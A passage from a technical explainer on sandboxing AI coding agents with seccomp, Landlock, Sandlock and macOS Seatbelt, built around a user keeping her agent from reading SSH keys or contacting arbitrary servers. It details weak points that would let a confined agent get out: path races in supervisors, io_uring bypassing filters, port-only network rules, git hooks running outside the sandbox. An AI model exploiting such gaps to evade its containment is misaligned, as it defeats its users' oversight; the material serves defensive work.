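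The ban reflects experience with earlier sandboxes that did inspect paths, using a technique called system call interposition. MIT's *6.1810 2025 Lecture 7* (2025) gives the example that motivated Janus, one of the first of these sandboxes. The Netscape browser opened PostScript documents in a viewer called Ghostscript, which let a document read and write other files and start programs. Like Ana's agent, the viewer carried out instructions that came with material from strangers.

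In the later version of Janus that Garfinkel describes, a kernel module paused each sensitive call and an ordinary process approved or refused it. That process had to interpret each path as the kernel would, allowing for links, relative paths and processes with different root directories, and at first it got some of these wrong. Garfinkel's team fixed this by having the kernel resolve each path on behalf of the monitored process. Janus also kept its own record of each socket's type, which could differ from the kernel's. Experienced Unix programmers had written that code and several other people had read it, but the mistake was found only during a rewrite years later.

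In *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), Watson demonstrated race conditions in three other interposition systems, GSWTK, Systrace and CerbNG. He noted that commercial antivirus software also widely used interposition.

### Passing the call to a supervisor

Since Linux 5.0, a filter can hand a call to a supervisor outside the sandbox by returning `USER_NOTIF`. The Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes the exchange:

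1. The process installs the filter and receives a file descriptor for notifications, which it passes to the supervisor.
2. When the filter returns `USER_NOTIF`, the kernel suspends the thread and sends the supervisor the record of the call, the thread's ID and a number that identifies the request.
3. A supervisor with sufficient rights can read the thread's memory and find the path behind the pointer.
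4. The supervisor either supplies a result, in which case the original call never runs, or tells the kernel to continue the call.

The supervisor can supply any result. In the manual's sample program, when the process asks to create the directory `/tmp/x`, the supervisor creates it and returns 6, the length of the path, although the real call would return 0. A supervisor can also open a file or socket itself and add it to the process's open files. Container managers use notification to mount file systems for containers that lack the privilege to do so.

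Ana can't safely use a supervisor that reads each path, refuses those under `~/.ssh` and continues the rest. The earlier race recurs because another thread can replace the path after the supervisor reads it and before the kernel continues the call. According to the manual, the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions". A supervisor may continue a call only if the kernel or another security mechanism would block any dangerous version of it.

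The manual sets further conditions:

- After opening the thread's memory, the supervisor must check that the request is still pending. The thread may have ended, and the kernel may have given its ID to an unrelated one.
- It must check again between reading the memory and acting on the contents, because a signal can interrupt the call and the program may then reuse that memory.
- It must never write to the process's memory.

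Current kernel documentation also describes an option that restarts a call if a signal interrupts it before the supervisor has received the notification. The supervisor must evaluate the restarted call from scratch because the memory may have changed.

The manual's reason for the prohibition doesn't apply to every supervisor. The race occurs because the kernel reads the memory again after the check. A supervisor can avoid it by copying an argument once, checking the copy and carrying out the operation itself from that copy, as the supervisor in Wang and Zheng's Sandlock does with network addresses. For files, though, such a supervisor would still have to resolve every path correctly, which Janus at first failed to do.

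### Requests that arrive in batches

A seccomp filter runs once per system call, so it can fully check a request only if that request has its own call. Some kernel interfaces bundle requests together. On 32-bit PCs, for example, the `socketcall` system call handles many socket operations. Its first argument is a number that identifies the operation, but the operation's own arguments are behind a pointer, which the filter can't follow.

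With `io_uring`, a newer Linux interface, a process writes a list of requests, such as opening a file or sending data, into memory it shares with the kernel, and can submit the whole list with a single system call. The filter receives the number of the submitting call but nothing about the requests, so a rule against `socket` does not apply to a socket requested this way. `io_uring` therefore needs its own rule, usually one that refuses the call that sets it up. LSMs such as SELinux are less exposed because their hooks run later, when the kernel carries out each request.

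### Who uses filters

Chrome, Firefox and OpenSSH install their own seccomp filters. Docker applies a default filter to its containers that blocks system calls ordinary programs in a container rarely need. systemd, which starts background services on most Linux systems, can install a filter from a line in a service's configuration file. Docker and systemd let someone other than the program's developer choose the rules without changing the program's code.

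These filters mainly protect the kernel. According to the kernel documentation, programs never use many of the system calls available to them, and developers keep finding bugs in the code behind those calls. If a filter refuses a call, a hostile program can't use that call to reach a bug. This matters to Ana because a program that takes over the kernel can ignore all her other rules. The documentation states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox", only a tool for people who build sandboxes.

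Few developers write filters of their own. Alhindi and Hallett (2024), in *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems*, searched the source code of nearly all packages in two Linux distributions in 2023:

| | Debian 11 | Fedora 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Packages that use seccomp directly | 406 (0.68%) | 396 (0.62%) |
| Packages that depend on a sandboxed package | 16.97% | 37.28% |
| Direct users that also check arguments | 82% | 79% |

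In these figures, related packages built from the same source count separately, and 97 of Debian's 406 are versions of Firefox. A package also counts as depending on a sandboxed one even if it only needs the OpenSSH client for a minor feature. But the search covered only each package's own source, so it missed filters that Docker or systemd apply from outside.

On OpenBSD, 1.48% of packages directly used the system's own sandboxing calls, about twice the share on Linux. OpenBSD's main mechanism, Pledge, lets a developer permit broad groups of operations, such as reading files, instead of individual system calls. But child processes do not inherit a Pledge sandbox, which would be a serious gap for an agent that works by running commands.

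### How developers fare with it

For *Playing in the Sandbox* (2025), Alhindi and Hallett watched seven developers with seccomp experience try to confine a 115-line C program. The program checked whether a port on a remote server was open and wrote the result to a log file. The developers had an hour and could use any documentation.

Six of them produced working filters, all different. Each filter was an allow-list of between 9 and 27 system calls. Two developers had run the program under `strace`, a tool that prints each system call a program makes, and allowed everything it printed. That included 15 calls the program needed only at startup or not at all, including the one that starts other programs. Two of the six filters, one of them copied from `strace` output, omitted the call the program uses to exit after an error.

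One developer gave the `strace` output to ChatGPT and asked for a filter. The first version allowed every call by default. After he corrected that, the program still crashed after a few rounds, when it tried to rename its log file. It does this only once the file reaches a certain size, and the trace had ended before then. He took the longest of the six. The seventh developer copied a raw BPF filter from an earlier project and spent the session trying to understand it.

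Only one participant restricted arguments. He limited `socket` to IPv4 internet connections, which also blocks Unix domain sockets, and limited each write to at most 32 bits. Another chose not to restrict `socket` because the filter would break if the server moved to IPv6. In the earlier survey, by contrast, about 80% of packages with filters checked arguments. That survey covered finished software, often large projects such as Firefox, while these developers had an hour and a toy program. Alhindi and Hallett also acknowledge that seven people are too few to generalise from.

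Writing an allow-list for an agent is even harder. The test program did the same few things in a loop, and skilled people still missed calls it needed. A trace of an agent's earlier tasks has the same weakness as the logs that `audit2allow` turns into SELinux rules. An allow-list broad enough for every shell, compiler and package manager the agent might run would permit a large part of Linux's system calls. A short deny-list is therefore often more practical for agents, despite the manual's advice.

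### What seccomp can do for Ana's rules

seccomp cannot express any of Ana's three rules as she stated them. It can stop the agent from opening files for writing, because the flags that request write access are a plain number in `openat`. (A newer call, `openat2`, puts them behind a pointer, so the filter would have to refuse that call altogether.) But this would apply to every file, and the agent could no longer edit `~/project`. Her keys are out of reach of any filter rule that still lets the agent read its own source code.

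A filter can't enforce the registry rule for a similar reason. A program connects to a server with the call `connect`, which takes a pointer to the server's address. The filter can't read the address behind the pointer, so it can only refuse internet sockets entirely or allow connections to any server. Refusing them would suit a test run that needs no network, but it would also break tests that contact a server on Ana's own laptop.

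She can still use seccomp to keep the agent away from `ssh-agent`, disable `sudo` and block parts of the kernel that her tools never use. For the file rules, she needs a mechanism that checks access after the kernel has resolved the path, as SELinux does, but that her harness can set up without root.

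## Landlock: file and network rules a program sets for itself

Landlock is a Linux security module that lets an ordinary process restrict its own access to files, network ports and other processes. Like SELinux, it checks access after the kernel has resolved a path, so its rules can treat `~/project` and `~/.ssh` differently. It works without root, as seccomp does. Ana's harness can use it to enforce both of her file rules, but only a weak version of her registry rule.

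When Landlock was being developed, an ordinary user could not load an SELinux policy, and a seccomp filter could not read a file path. Seccomp inspired Landlock, according to the documentation for a 2017 version of the patches (archived by Openwall). In that version, only a process with one of root's most powerful capabilities could create a Landlock sandbox, but the stated goal was to let any process restrict itself safely. Landlock entered the standard kernel with Linux 5.13 in 2021.

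### Three system calls

Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, the module's guide in the kernel documentation, describes three calls:

1. `landlock_create_ruleset` creates an empty ruleset. The process lists the kinds of access that the ruleset handles, such as reading files or connecting to TCP ports. The ruleset will refuse all of these unless a rule allows them.
2. `landlock_add_rule` adds an exception. It names a directory, a file or a port, and the kinds of access to allow there. A rule for a directory covers everything below it.
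3. `landlock_restrict_self` applies the ruleset to the calling thread. The thread can't remove it afterwards, and every process the thread starts inherits it.

A harness can make these calls in a child process just before the child starts the shell, which is also when it would install a seccomp filter. As with seccomp, an unprivileged process must also set `no_new_privs`.

Landlock restricts only the kinds of access that a ruleset handles. The one exception is moving or linking files between directories, which Landlock denies under every ruleset unless a rule allows it. Old programs keep working when a new kernel adds restrictions, because their rulesets don't handle the new kinds of access. But an old harness gets no extra protection from a new kernel until somebody updates the harness.

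### A ruleset for Ana's agent

Here are Ana's rules in a shorthand for the three calls, with Landlock's own names for the access rights but without their long prefixes:

```
# 1. Refuse all of this unless a rule below allows it.
handle files:     every file right Landlock has
handle network:   CONNECT_TCP, BIND_TCP, CONNECT_SEND_UDP, BIND_UDP
scope:            SIGNAL, ABSTRACT_UNIX_SOCKET

# 2. Exceptions.
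allow /usr        READ_FILE, READ_DIR, EXECUTE
allow /etc        READ_FILE, READ_DIR
allow /dev/null   READ_FILE, WRITE_FILE
allow ~/project   READ_FILE, READ_DIR, EXECUTE, WRITE_FILE, TRUNCATE,
                  MAKE_REG, MAKE_DIR, MAKE_SYM,
                  REMOVE_FILE, REMOVE_DIR, REFER
allow port 443    CONNECT_TCP         # encrypted web traffic
allow port 53     CONNECT_SEND_UDP    # looking up server names
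allow port 0      BIND_UDP            # any free local port, for replies

# 3. Apply this to the process and everything it starts.
restrict self

# No rule mentions ~/.ssh.
```

A working list would be longer, because build tools also need temporary directories and somewhere to keep downloaded packages. It would still be far shorter than the SELinux policy, and Ana wouldn't need to label any files.

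When the agent runs `cat ~/project/notes.txt`, the kernel checks the permission bits and then calls Landlock's hook. Landlock starts at the file and works up through `project`, `ana` and `home` to the root directory, checking for a rule that grants reading. One is enough, and the rule for `~/project` grants it. No rule on the path to a key in `~/.ssh` grants reading, so `cat` prints "Permission denied". For the same reason, the agent can't read the forgotten file with Ana's cloud password.

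Landlock can block a program from reading a file even when the file's permission bits allow it. In an example from the Linux kernel documentation, a sample program named `sandboxer` allows access to a few system directories and `/tmp`, then runs `cat /etc/passwd`. Any user can normally read that file, but the command fails because no Landlock rule covers it.

A rule applies to the directory, not its name. If Ana renames `~/project` while the agent is working, the rule still applies. If she deletes the directory and creates a new one with the same name, the agent loses access until the harness starts a command with a new ruleset.

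A hard link is a second name for the same file, so a link in `~/project` to one of Ana's keys would make the key readable under the project's rule. The agent can't create such a link, because Landlock requires the `REFER` right on both directories and blocks any move or link that would give the file more access rights than it had before.

The ruleset also stops the agent from reaching `ssh-agent` and Ana's unlocked keys, without blocking every Unix domain socket as the seccomp filter did. Landlock's file rights now include `RESOLVE_UNIX`, which controls connections to sockets that have a path. This right applies only to sockets created outside the sandbox, so a test suite that creates its own socket still works.

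Landlock protects Ana's other programs too. A sandboxed process can't attach to her editor as a debugger and use the editor's rights, because Landlock lets it trace only processes in its own sandbox or one nested inside it. The two `scope` entries apply the same limit to signals, which can stop another program, and to connections to Unix domain sockets that have a name but no file.

### A secret inside the project

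Suppose `~/project` contains a file named `.env` with a database password. Ana wants to allow access to everything in the project except that file, but Landlock has no rules that deny access. The rule for `~/project` grants read access to everything below it, and a second rule for `.env` could only add permissions.

Ana could leave out the rule for `~/project` and list the other files and directories in it one by one. The agent could then edit `~/project/src`, but it couldn't do anything useful with a new file at the top of the project, because no rule would cover it. The list would also go out of date whenever she added a directory. Cursor, an AI code editor, faces the same problem with files that developers tell it to ignore. The simplest solution is to keep the password outside the project.

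A second ruleset doesn't help either. Landlock lets a process stack rulesets, and an access must pass all of them, but each is still a list of what to allow, so excluding `.env` in the second ruleset would take the same list of everything else.

Stacking is more useful for dropping access partway through a task, as with seccomp filters. Once the packages are installed, a script could apply a second ruleset with the same file rules and no ports, so the tests can edit the project but not open a TCP connection. Each layer is permanent, and Landlock allows at most 16. Salaün warns that this can be a problem for shells and container managers, which start programs that may want to add layers of their own.

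### Any server, on one port

The rule for port 443 lets the agent connect to that port on any server, because Landlock's network rules specify only a port number. They can't restrict the connection to the registry's host name or address. The rule for port 53 lets the agent look up names, but also lets it send data to any server that listens on that port.

An egress proxy doesn't fully solve this. If the proxy runs on Ana's laptop on port 8080, she can allow only that port. But the agent can then connect to port 8080 on every other machine, and an attacker can easily run a server on that port. She could instead allow no ports and let the agent reach the proxy through one Unix domain socket, though many package installers expect a proxy at an ordinary network address.

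The rules also cover only TCP and UDP. Linux supports other protocols, including SCTP and multipath TCP. An early version of Landlock blocked some of them by mistake under its TCP rules, but the developers fixed that bug. Anyone who wants to block all network access should therefore add a seccomp filter that blocks internet sockets.

### Twelve versions

Landlock has grown in steps, and each step has a version number that a program can request from the kernel:

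| Version | What it added |
|---|---|
| 1 | Rules for reading, writing, executing, creating and deleting files |
| 2 | Moving and linking files between directories, which version 1 always refused |
| 3 | Control over truncating files |
| 4 | Rules for TCP ports |
| 5 | Control over device-specific commands (`ioctl`) |
| 6 | Limits on signals and on Unix domain sockets without a file |
| 7 | Options for logging refusals |
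| 8 | Applying a ruleset to all of a process's threads at once |
| 9 | Control over connections to Unix domain sockets with a path |
| 10 | Rules for UDP ports, and a way to silence expected log entries |
| 11 | Setting `no_new_privs` in the same call that applies the ruleset |
| 12 | Rules for capabilities and namespaces |

Some of Landlock's early gaps were serious. Under versions 1 and 2, a program could truncate a file to nothing even if it had no right to write to it. Landlock gained port rules only in Linux 6.7, through changes merged in 2023.

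A version 12 ruleset can forbid the agent from creating a user namespace or from using the capabilities it would gain there. A user namespace is a group of processes with its own set of user IDs. An ordinary process can create one without special rights, and inside it the process holds all of root's capabilities. These capabilities don't apply to the rest of the machine, but they let the process reach kernel code that it otherwise couldn't, and that code may contain bugs.

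Ana probably can't use version 12 yet, because the newest stable kernel, Linux 7.3, only has version 11. Salaün submitted version 11 in August in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1*, and Linux 7.3 was released on 18 October 2026, according to Open Source Watch's *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*. By a convention in the kernel's source code, the version number rises at most once per release, so version 12 presumably belongs to Linux 7.4. When Linux 7.4 entered testing on 1 November, Larabel (2026), in *Linux 7.4-rc1 Released With Nice Performance Improvements*, expected the finished release around 20 December.

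A harness that runs on many people's laptops will run on some older kernels, so its developers have to decide what it does when Landlock features are missing. Salaün strongly encourages a best-effort approach, in which the program drops the restrictions the kernel doesn't support and enforces the rest. His sample code runs without a sandbox if Landlock is missing entirely. The best-effort approach makes sense for a document viewer that uses Landlock as a precaution against its own bugs, since some protection is better than none. But it's a poor default for Ana's agent, because on a kernel older than 6.7 the same code would silently drop her port rules, and she would still believe they applied.

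### Operations that no ruleset covers

Even the newest version of Landlock can't restrict some file operations. Salaün lists `stat`, which reports a file's size and dates, along with `chmod`, `chown` and several others. Ana's agent can't read her keys, but it can still find out that they exist and change their permissions. If it made a private key readable by everyone, other accounts on the laptop could read it, and `ssh` would normally refuse to use it.

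Landlock checks permission to read and write when a program opens a file. A process keeps its access to files that were already open when it applied the ruleset, so the harness should close them first. SELinux checks again at each read and write.

A process under Landlock's file rules can't mount file systems, which breaks tools that build containers. If the machine uses OverlayFS, a file system that combines several directories into one, a rule for one of the source directories does not apply to the combined view, so the rules have to name the directories the agent will use.

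### Confining writes during training

Developers also need sandboxes while they train agents, because a model that learns by trial and error will run many bad commands. In *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, Su and Wen (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model, to find information and edit files through the shell. Its commands ran in a sandbox that stopped them after ten seconds. The model made four attempts at each task, with up to six steps per attempt, and its reward depended on the answer it gave or the files it left behind.

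In such a setting, a stray write can do harm even if it destroys nothing valuable. If one attempt could change another's files, it could also change the other's reward, and the model would learn from a false result. Landlock could confine each attempt's writes to its own workspace. According to Salaün's guide, a policy is guaranteed to stay in force on all descendants of the thread that adopts it, so a command the model invents can't escape the limit by starting other programs.

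A ruleset that only confines writes can be very short. It handles the rights that change files, allows them only in the workspace, and leaves reading unrestricted. Ana needs to restrict reading too, since her main worry is an agent that reads her keys. Landlock has no rule for how long a program may run, so a time limit like Su and Wen's needs a separate timer.

### Sandlock: adding a supervisor

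Sandlock, the agent sandbox by Wang and Zheng, combines Landlock with seccomp to fill some of these gaps. Landlock or a seccomp filter enforces a rule in the kernel if the rule's outcome is fixed before the command starts. When the outcome depends on something that happens while the command runs, a supervisor process decides, using seccomp's user notification.

Ana's registry rule needs the supervisor. It works like this:

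1. Sandlock looks up the registry's host name once and keeps the resulting addresses.
2. It creates a child process, which applies a Landlock ruleset for the files and then a seccomp filter.
3. The child waits until the supervisor is ready, then starts the agent's command.
4. When the command tries to connect to a server, the filter passes the call to the supervisor.
5. The supervisor copies the address, compares the copy with its list, and makes the connection itself if the address is on it.

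Connecting from the copy avoids the race between check and use. Looking up the name only once also stops an attacker from pointing it to a different address during the task. But the rule applies to addresses, so any other site that shares an address with the registry remains reachable. Sandlock can also pass web requests through a local proxy that checks the host, path and method. The proxy can read encrypted requests only if the agent's tools first trust a certificate authority that belongs to the sandbox.

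The supervisor can also change the rules during a task. The harness registers a function that Sandlock calls when the agent starts a program or opens a connection. If the program is the test runner, the function can withdraw network access for the rest of the run. The program's name is only a hint about which phase the task has reached, and the protection comes from the network restriction. Wang and Zheng warn against using program names as a security boundary, because hostile code can rename a tool or write its own version.

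Sandlock can also redirect the agent's file changes to a separate directory. When the command ends, the harness can apply the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. If the agent deletes the wrong part of `~/project`, Ana can discard the changes, but she can't take back data the agent has already sent over the network.

For tasks that mix private data with untrusted web pages, Sandlock can run a chain of commands, each with its own rules. The first command might read the private data without network access and pass a result to a second command that has network access but can't open the files. The kernel enforces the separation, but Sandlock doesn't inspect what passes between the two, so a hijacked first command could still put secrets in its output.

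Sandlock requires Landlock version 6, available in Linux 6.12 or later. It won't run on an older kernel, contrary to Salaün's best-effort advice. It also denies any operation it can't check safely. Version 6 can't restrict access to Unix domain sockets with a path, so on the oldest kernels that Sandlock accepts, Landlock alone can't stop an agent from connecting to `ssh-agent`.

### What Sandlock costs

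Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock themselves, and Wang works at Multikernel Technologies, which publishes it. They used a modest machine with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. The startup figures are medians of 20 runs of `echo`, a command that does almost nothing. The figures for Redis, an in-memory database, are medians of five runs of a standard benchmark with 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients.

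| | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to run `echo` | about 1 ms | about 6 ms | about 44 times Sandlock's |
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | about 76% of the rate with no sandbox |
| Redis response time, 99th percentile | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | about three times as long |
| Round trip of a small message, median | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

Sandlock adds about 5 ms to each command, while Docker takes roughly 250 ms. The difference would be noticeable for an agent that runs dozens of commands a minute. But the Docker figure includes creating a new container for every command, so a harness that kept one container open for the whole task would spend much of that time only once.

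The Redis result shows that Landlock and a seccomp filter add almost no overhead once a program is running. That test used Sandlock's default static rules, so it doesn't cover the host rule that Ana wants. The last row of the table covers that rule, because every message in that test goes through the supervisor, and Sandlock is nearly three times as slow as Docker there. The extra 35 microseconds hardly matter for an agent that downloads packages or waits for a model provider, since those requests take a tenth of a second or more.

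Wang and Zheng also tested whether the sandbox enforces its rules, such as by trying to read a file outside the permitted directories or connect to a server that isn't on the list. Sandlock passed all ten checks, but these were simple cases with a known right answer, and none involved a skilled attacker trying to break out. Sandlock accepts a list of denied paths, which might let Ana block access to `.env` in her project, but none of the checks tried a denied file inside an allowed directory.

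## macOS: Seatbelt profiles, the App Sandbox and privacy permissions

Seatbelt is the macOS kernel sandbox. Like Landlock, it confines a process and everything it starts, and a user can set it up without root. It can also block access to a single file inside a directory that the agent may otherwise use, which Landlock can't. If Ana works on a Mac, Seatbelt and an egress proxy can together enforce all three of her rules.

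Since 2016, Apple has discouraged developers from using `sandbox-exec`, the command that starts a program under a Seatbelt profile. Apple recommends the App Sandbox instead, which works well for finished apps but badly for a tool that runs arbitrary commands. macOS also asks the user before an app reads certain folders, but `~/.ssh` isn't one of them. When deciding whether to ask, macOS treats Ana's agent as part of her terminal.

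### How the kernel checks a request

The macOS kernel has a framework of hooks much like the one for Linux Security Modules. It has around 300 of them, according to *Sandboxing on macOS* (2024), and most correspond to particular system calls or file operations. Seatbelt is a kernel extension that uses many of these hooks. When a process tries to read a file, this happens:

1. The kernel calls the hook early in the system call and passes it the details of the request.
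2. Seatbelt translates the hook into a named operation, such as `file-read-data`.
3. It checks the operation against the platform policy, a set of rules from Apple that applies to every process on the Mac.
4. If the process has a profile of its own, Seatbelt checks that too.
5. If either check fails, the process normally gets the error "Operation not permitted", and Seatbelt logs the refusal.

Unless somebody gives Ana's agent a profile, her Mac skips step 4 and the agent can read her keys, just as it could on Linux.

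The kernel receives a profile as a list of simple instructions, much like a seccomp filter, except that these instructions can test a file's path.

### The profile language

People write profiles in a dialect of Scheme, a programming language with a lot of parentheses. A rule consists of an action, one or more operations, and usually some filters:

`(allow file-read* (literal "/private/etc/hosts") (subpath "/usr"))`

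This rule allows a program to read one file and everything under `/usr`. `file-read*` covers a group of operations, including reading a file's contents and reading its size and dates. The `literal` filter matches one path, `subpath` matches a directory and everything below it, and `regex` matches a pattern. One matching filter is enough unless the author combines them with `require-all`. `require-not` reverses the filter it wraps.

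A default rule decides every request that no other rule matches. `(deny default)` makes the profile an allow-list, and `(allow default)` makes it a deny-list. The tutorial *sandbox-exec* on technoclub.bearblog.dev has a sample deny-list profile for a terminal session that should not read personal files. The profile blocks the network and stops programs from reading Documents, Pictures and Desktop. A program in that session could still read `~/.ssh` and overwrite the documents it isn't allowed to read.

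When two rules for the same operation match a request, the later one wins, so an exception has to come after the rule it limits. Putting the exception inside the first rule with `require-not` avoids this dependence on order. Chromium's *Mac Sandbox V2 Design Doc* points out that Apple has published no official description of the language, so Ana should test every exception she writes.

### A profile for Ana's agent

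Suppose Ana's home directory is `/Users/ana`, and an egress proxy that accepts only the registry's host name listens on port 8080 of her Mac. The core of a profile looks like this:

```
(version 1)
(deny default)                  ; refuse whatever no rule allows
(import "system.sb")            ; shared libraries and other basics

(allow process-exec*)           ; start programs
(allow process-fork)            ; create child processes
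(allow sysctl-read)             ; read system settings
(allow file-read-metadata)      ; sizes and dates, not contents

(allow file-read*               ; command-line tools, read-only
  (subpath "/usr")
  (subpath "/bin")
  (subpath "/Library/Developer"))

(allow file-read* file-write*   ; the project
  (subpath (param "PROJECT")))

(deny file-read* file-write*    ; except its password file
  (literal (string-append (param "PROJECT") "/.env")))

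(allow network-outbound         ; the egress proxy on this Mac
  (remote ip "localhost:8080"))

; No rule mentions ~/.ssh.
```

The process rules and the metadata rule come from a minimal profile in a guide by the security company Trail of Bits. The imported `system.sb` is one of Apple's own profiles and covers system libraries, language settings and basic devices.

The harness stays outside the sandbox and starts each command like this:

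`sandbox-exec -f agent.sb -D PROJECT=/Users/ana/project zsh -c "make test"`

The `-f` option names the profile, and `-D` supplies the value of `PROJECT`, so Ana can use the same profile for several projects. A process can sandbox only itself, so `sandbox-exec` applies the profile to its own process and then runs the shell in that process. Neither the shell nor anything it starts can remove the profile.

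If the agent runs `cat` on one of Ana's keys, no rule allows it to read that path, so the default rule denies the read. Both project rules match `.env`, the file with the database password, and the later one denies the read.

The agent also can't change the permissions on her keys, because `file-write*` includes that operation, which Landlock can't restrict. It can still find out that the keys exist, since the profile lets it read metadata everywhere. The profile also blocks connections to `ssh-agent`, because Seatbelt treats connecting to a Unix domain socket as outbound network access, and no rule allows that socket.

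A working profile would be longer. Build tools need temporary directories and a place for downloaded packages, and many Mac programs rely on background services that they look up by name. Each of those services could act on the agent's behalf outside the sandbox, so Ana should allow only the ones her tools need.

On a Mac, `/tmp` and `/var` are links to directories under `/private`, so rules should use the full paths, `/private/tmp` and `/private/var`. Protection depends on a file's location, as with AppArmor.

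Scripts that the agent writes inside the project can also run later, outside the sandbox. Git runs scripts from `.git/hooks` when Ana commits, and she commits from her own terminal. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) gives rules from Cursor's profile that stop the agent from writing to that directory.

### Reaching only the registry

Seatbelt can control which hosts and ports a program reaches, according to jmmv.dev (2019). But the host in a rule can only be `localhost`, meaning the same Mac, or `*`, meaning any machine. Ana can't name the registry in her profile, so she allows only the proxy.

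This works better than the same arrangement under Landlock, whose port rules allow connections to a given port on any machine. Seatbelt's rule allows connections only to a port on Ana's Mac, so the agent can't bypass the proxy by contacting another server directly. Ana still has to configure her package installer to use the proxy.

### One profile per process

A process with a Seatbelt profile can't add another, so a script can't drop access partway through as it could with seccomp or Landlock. To run tests without network access, the harness has to start them as a separate command with a stricter profile. Trail of Bits recommends something similar for tools whose subcommands do very different jobs, such as building a web project and serving it.

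The limit also affects tools that sandbox their own work. Bazel, a build tool, uses `sandbox-exec` to isolate build steps, so its sandboxing would have to be off when it runs inside Ana's profile.

Seatbelt can widen a process's access while it runs. A program outside the sandbox issues a token, called a sandbox extension, for a file it can access itself. The sandboxed process redeems the token, and a rule in its profile determines what access it gets. The process can give up that access when it has finished with the file. A harness could use tokens to open an extra file after Ana approves it, but the method suits apps designed for it, and `cat` and most compilers contain no code to redeem tokens.

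### Deprecated, but widely used

Apple marks the `sandbox-exec` command as deprecated in its manual page, *SANDBOX-EXEC(1)*, meaning that Apple advises against using it and may remove it. Apple directs developers to the App Sandbox instead. According to Haugland, Seatbelt dates from 2007 and was deprecated in 2016.

Quinn, an engineer in Apple's developer support team, writes in the company forum thread *Restricting child process sandbox* that Apple doesn't support custom sandboxes and has never publicly documented the profile format. In another thread, *sandbox-exec file-write behaves unexpectedly*, he tells a developer to feel free to experiment with custom sandboxes but asks people not to ship products based on them.

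Many companies have done so anyway. Gas Town is a software project that was considering the command for its own agents. Its *macOS sandbox-exec Research Report* (2026) lists Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Bazel and Chromium among the command's users. The report's author ran the command on macOS 15 and saw no warnings. Chromium's developers prefer explicit profiles because they can audit them. Under their earlier approach, a new macOS release could have exposed the browser to more of the system without the developers noticing.

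Apple also uses the same machinery to sandbox its own applications, so it is unlikely to remove the kernel part soon. But it has not promised to keep the command or the language stable. A future release could break Ana's profile or change the effect of a rule without her noticing, so it makes sense to rerun a few forbidden actions after every macOS update to check that they are still blocked.

Quinn points to XPC services as a supported way to give one part of an app tighter limits. These are helper programs that come with the app and run as separate processes. Apple also offers Linux containers in virtual machines, but these can't run Mac programs.

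### The App Sandbox

The App Sandbox is a prewritten Seatbelt policy from Apple. A developer turns it on with an entitlement, a right written into the app's code signature, and adds more entitlements for the resources the app needs. System code applies the policy very early in the app's launch. Apple requires the App Sandbox for every app in the Mac App Store.

Entitlements save developers from writing low-level rules. Red Sweater, a Mac software company, looked at the file Apple uses to translate entitlements into these rules and found that the single printing entitlement becomes a set of permissions to contact printing services and read printer settings.

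Each sandboxed app gets its own directory, its container, in `~/Library/Containers`. The app can read and write freely there but not in the rest of the user's home directory. Apple's *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox* explains how it gets access to anything else:

1. The app asks macOS to show an open or save panel.
2. macOS runs the panel in a separate process, so the user can browse files that the app can't see.
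3. The user picks a file or folder.
4. macOS extends the app's sandbox to include it. Picking a folder includes everything inside it.

The app can save a bookmark to keep this access after it restarts.

This is a neat way to set policy, because Ana would give permission by choosing what to work on. If her agent were a sandboxed app, she could pick `~/project` in the panel, and the agent would get access to that folder but not to the contents of `~/.ssh`. Her registry rule would still need a proxy or another check, because the entitlement for outgoing connections allows them to any server.

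### Why it suits a finished app better

A coding agent mostly runs other people's programs and programs written within the past hour, whereas an image editor mostly runs code that its developer wrote, signed and tested.

According to Apple, an app's access to files the user picked doesn't allow it to run programs stored outside the app and its containers. Ana's agent might therefore compile the code in `~/project` but be unable to run the result. A helper tool inside the app must inherit the app's sandbox, and the forum post *Sandboxed Helper Tool Crashing in libsystem_secinit* explains that this requires the tool to have exactly two entitlements. A developer can set this up for one known tool, but not for every compiler and script an agent might use. Cursor chose Seatbelt partly because the App Sandbox would have required it to sign every program its agent might run.

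Even Apple's own developer tools can fail in the App Sandbox. In *Running commands for symbolication within the App Sandbox for Mac App Store*, a developer reports that an app's calls to `xcrun`, which finds and runs those tools, worked without the sandbox but failed with it.

Command-line tools also cannot show an open panel. The developer quoted in *Sandboxing a Command Line Tool With Paths As Arguments* had to make the main app ask for the folder and pass a bookmark to the tool.

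Apple's *Protecting user data with App Sandbox* lists several things that a desktop agent might be built to do but the sandbox prohibits, including sending scripting commands to arbitrary apps, controlling them through accessibility features, and closing them. Other abilities are available through entitlements, but each one weakens the sandbox. The Eclectic Light Company's *sandboxes* (2026), from a website about how Macs work, gives the example of an image editor that gains access to the Pictures folder and then the camera. A general-purpose agent would need far more access than an image editor.

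### Privacy permissions and the terminal

Mac users mostly encounter access control through prompts to allow or deny an app access to the camera or the Documents folder. These prompts come from Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), which also covers apps that don't use the App Sandbox. According to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*, apps have needed the user's consent since macOS 10.15 to access files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive and network volumes.

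The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) describes the file checks in macOS 26.4. When an app lists a protected folder or opens a file there for reading, the system service `sandboxd` sends the request to TCC for approval. TCC looks for an earlier decision and checks the app's signature. If it finds no decision, it prompts the user. If the user opens a file through the open panel, macOS treats that choice as permission and doesn't prompt again.

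This system does little for Ana's file rules. The Eclectic Light Company couldn't find a complete official list of protected folders, but its own list doesn't include `~/.ssh`. Its *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) says the protection can't be extended. The checks also apply only to reading, so an app without permission for Documents can still write files there if the ordinary permission bits allow it.

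TCC also can't distinguish the agent from Ana's other command-line programs. These programs have no windows in which to show a prompt, so TCC traces each one back to the app responsible for it. If Ana starts the agent from Terminal, Terminal is the responsible app.

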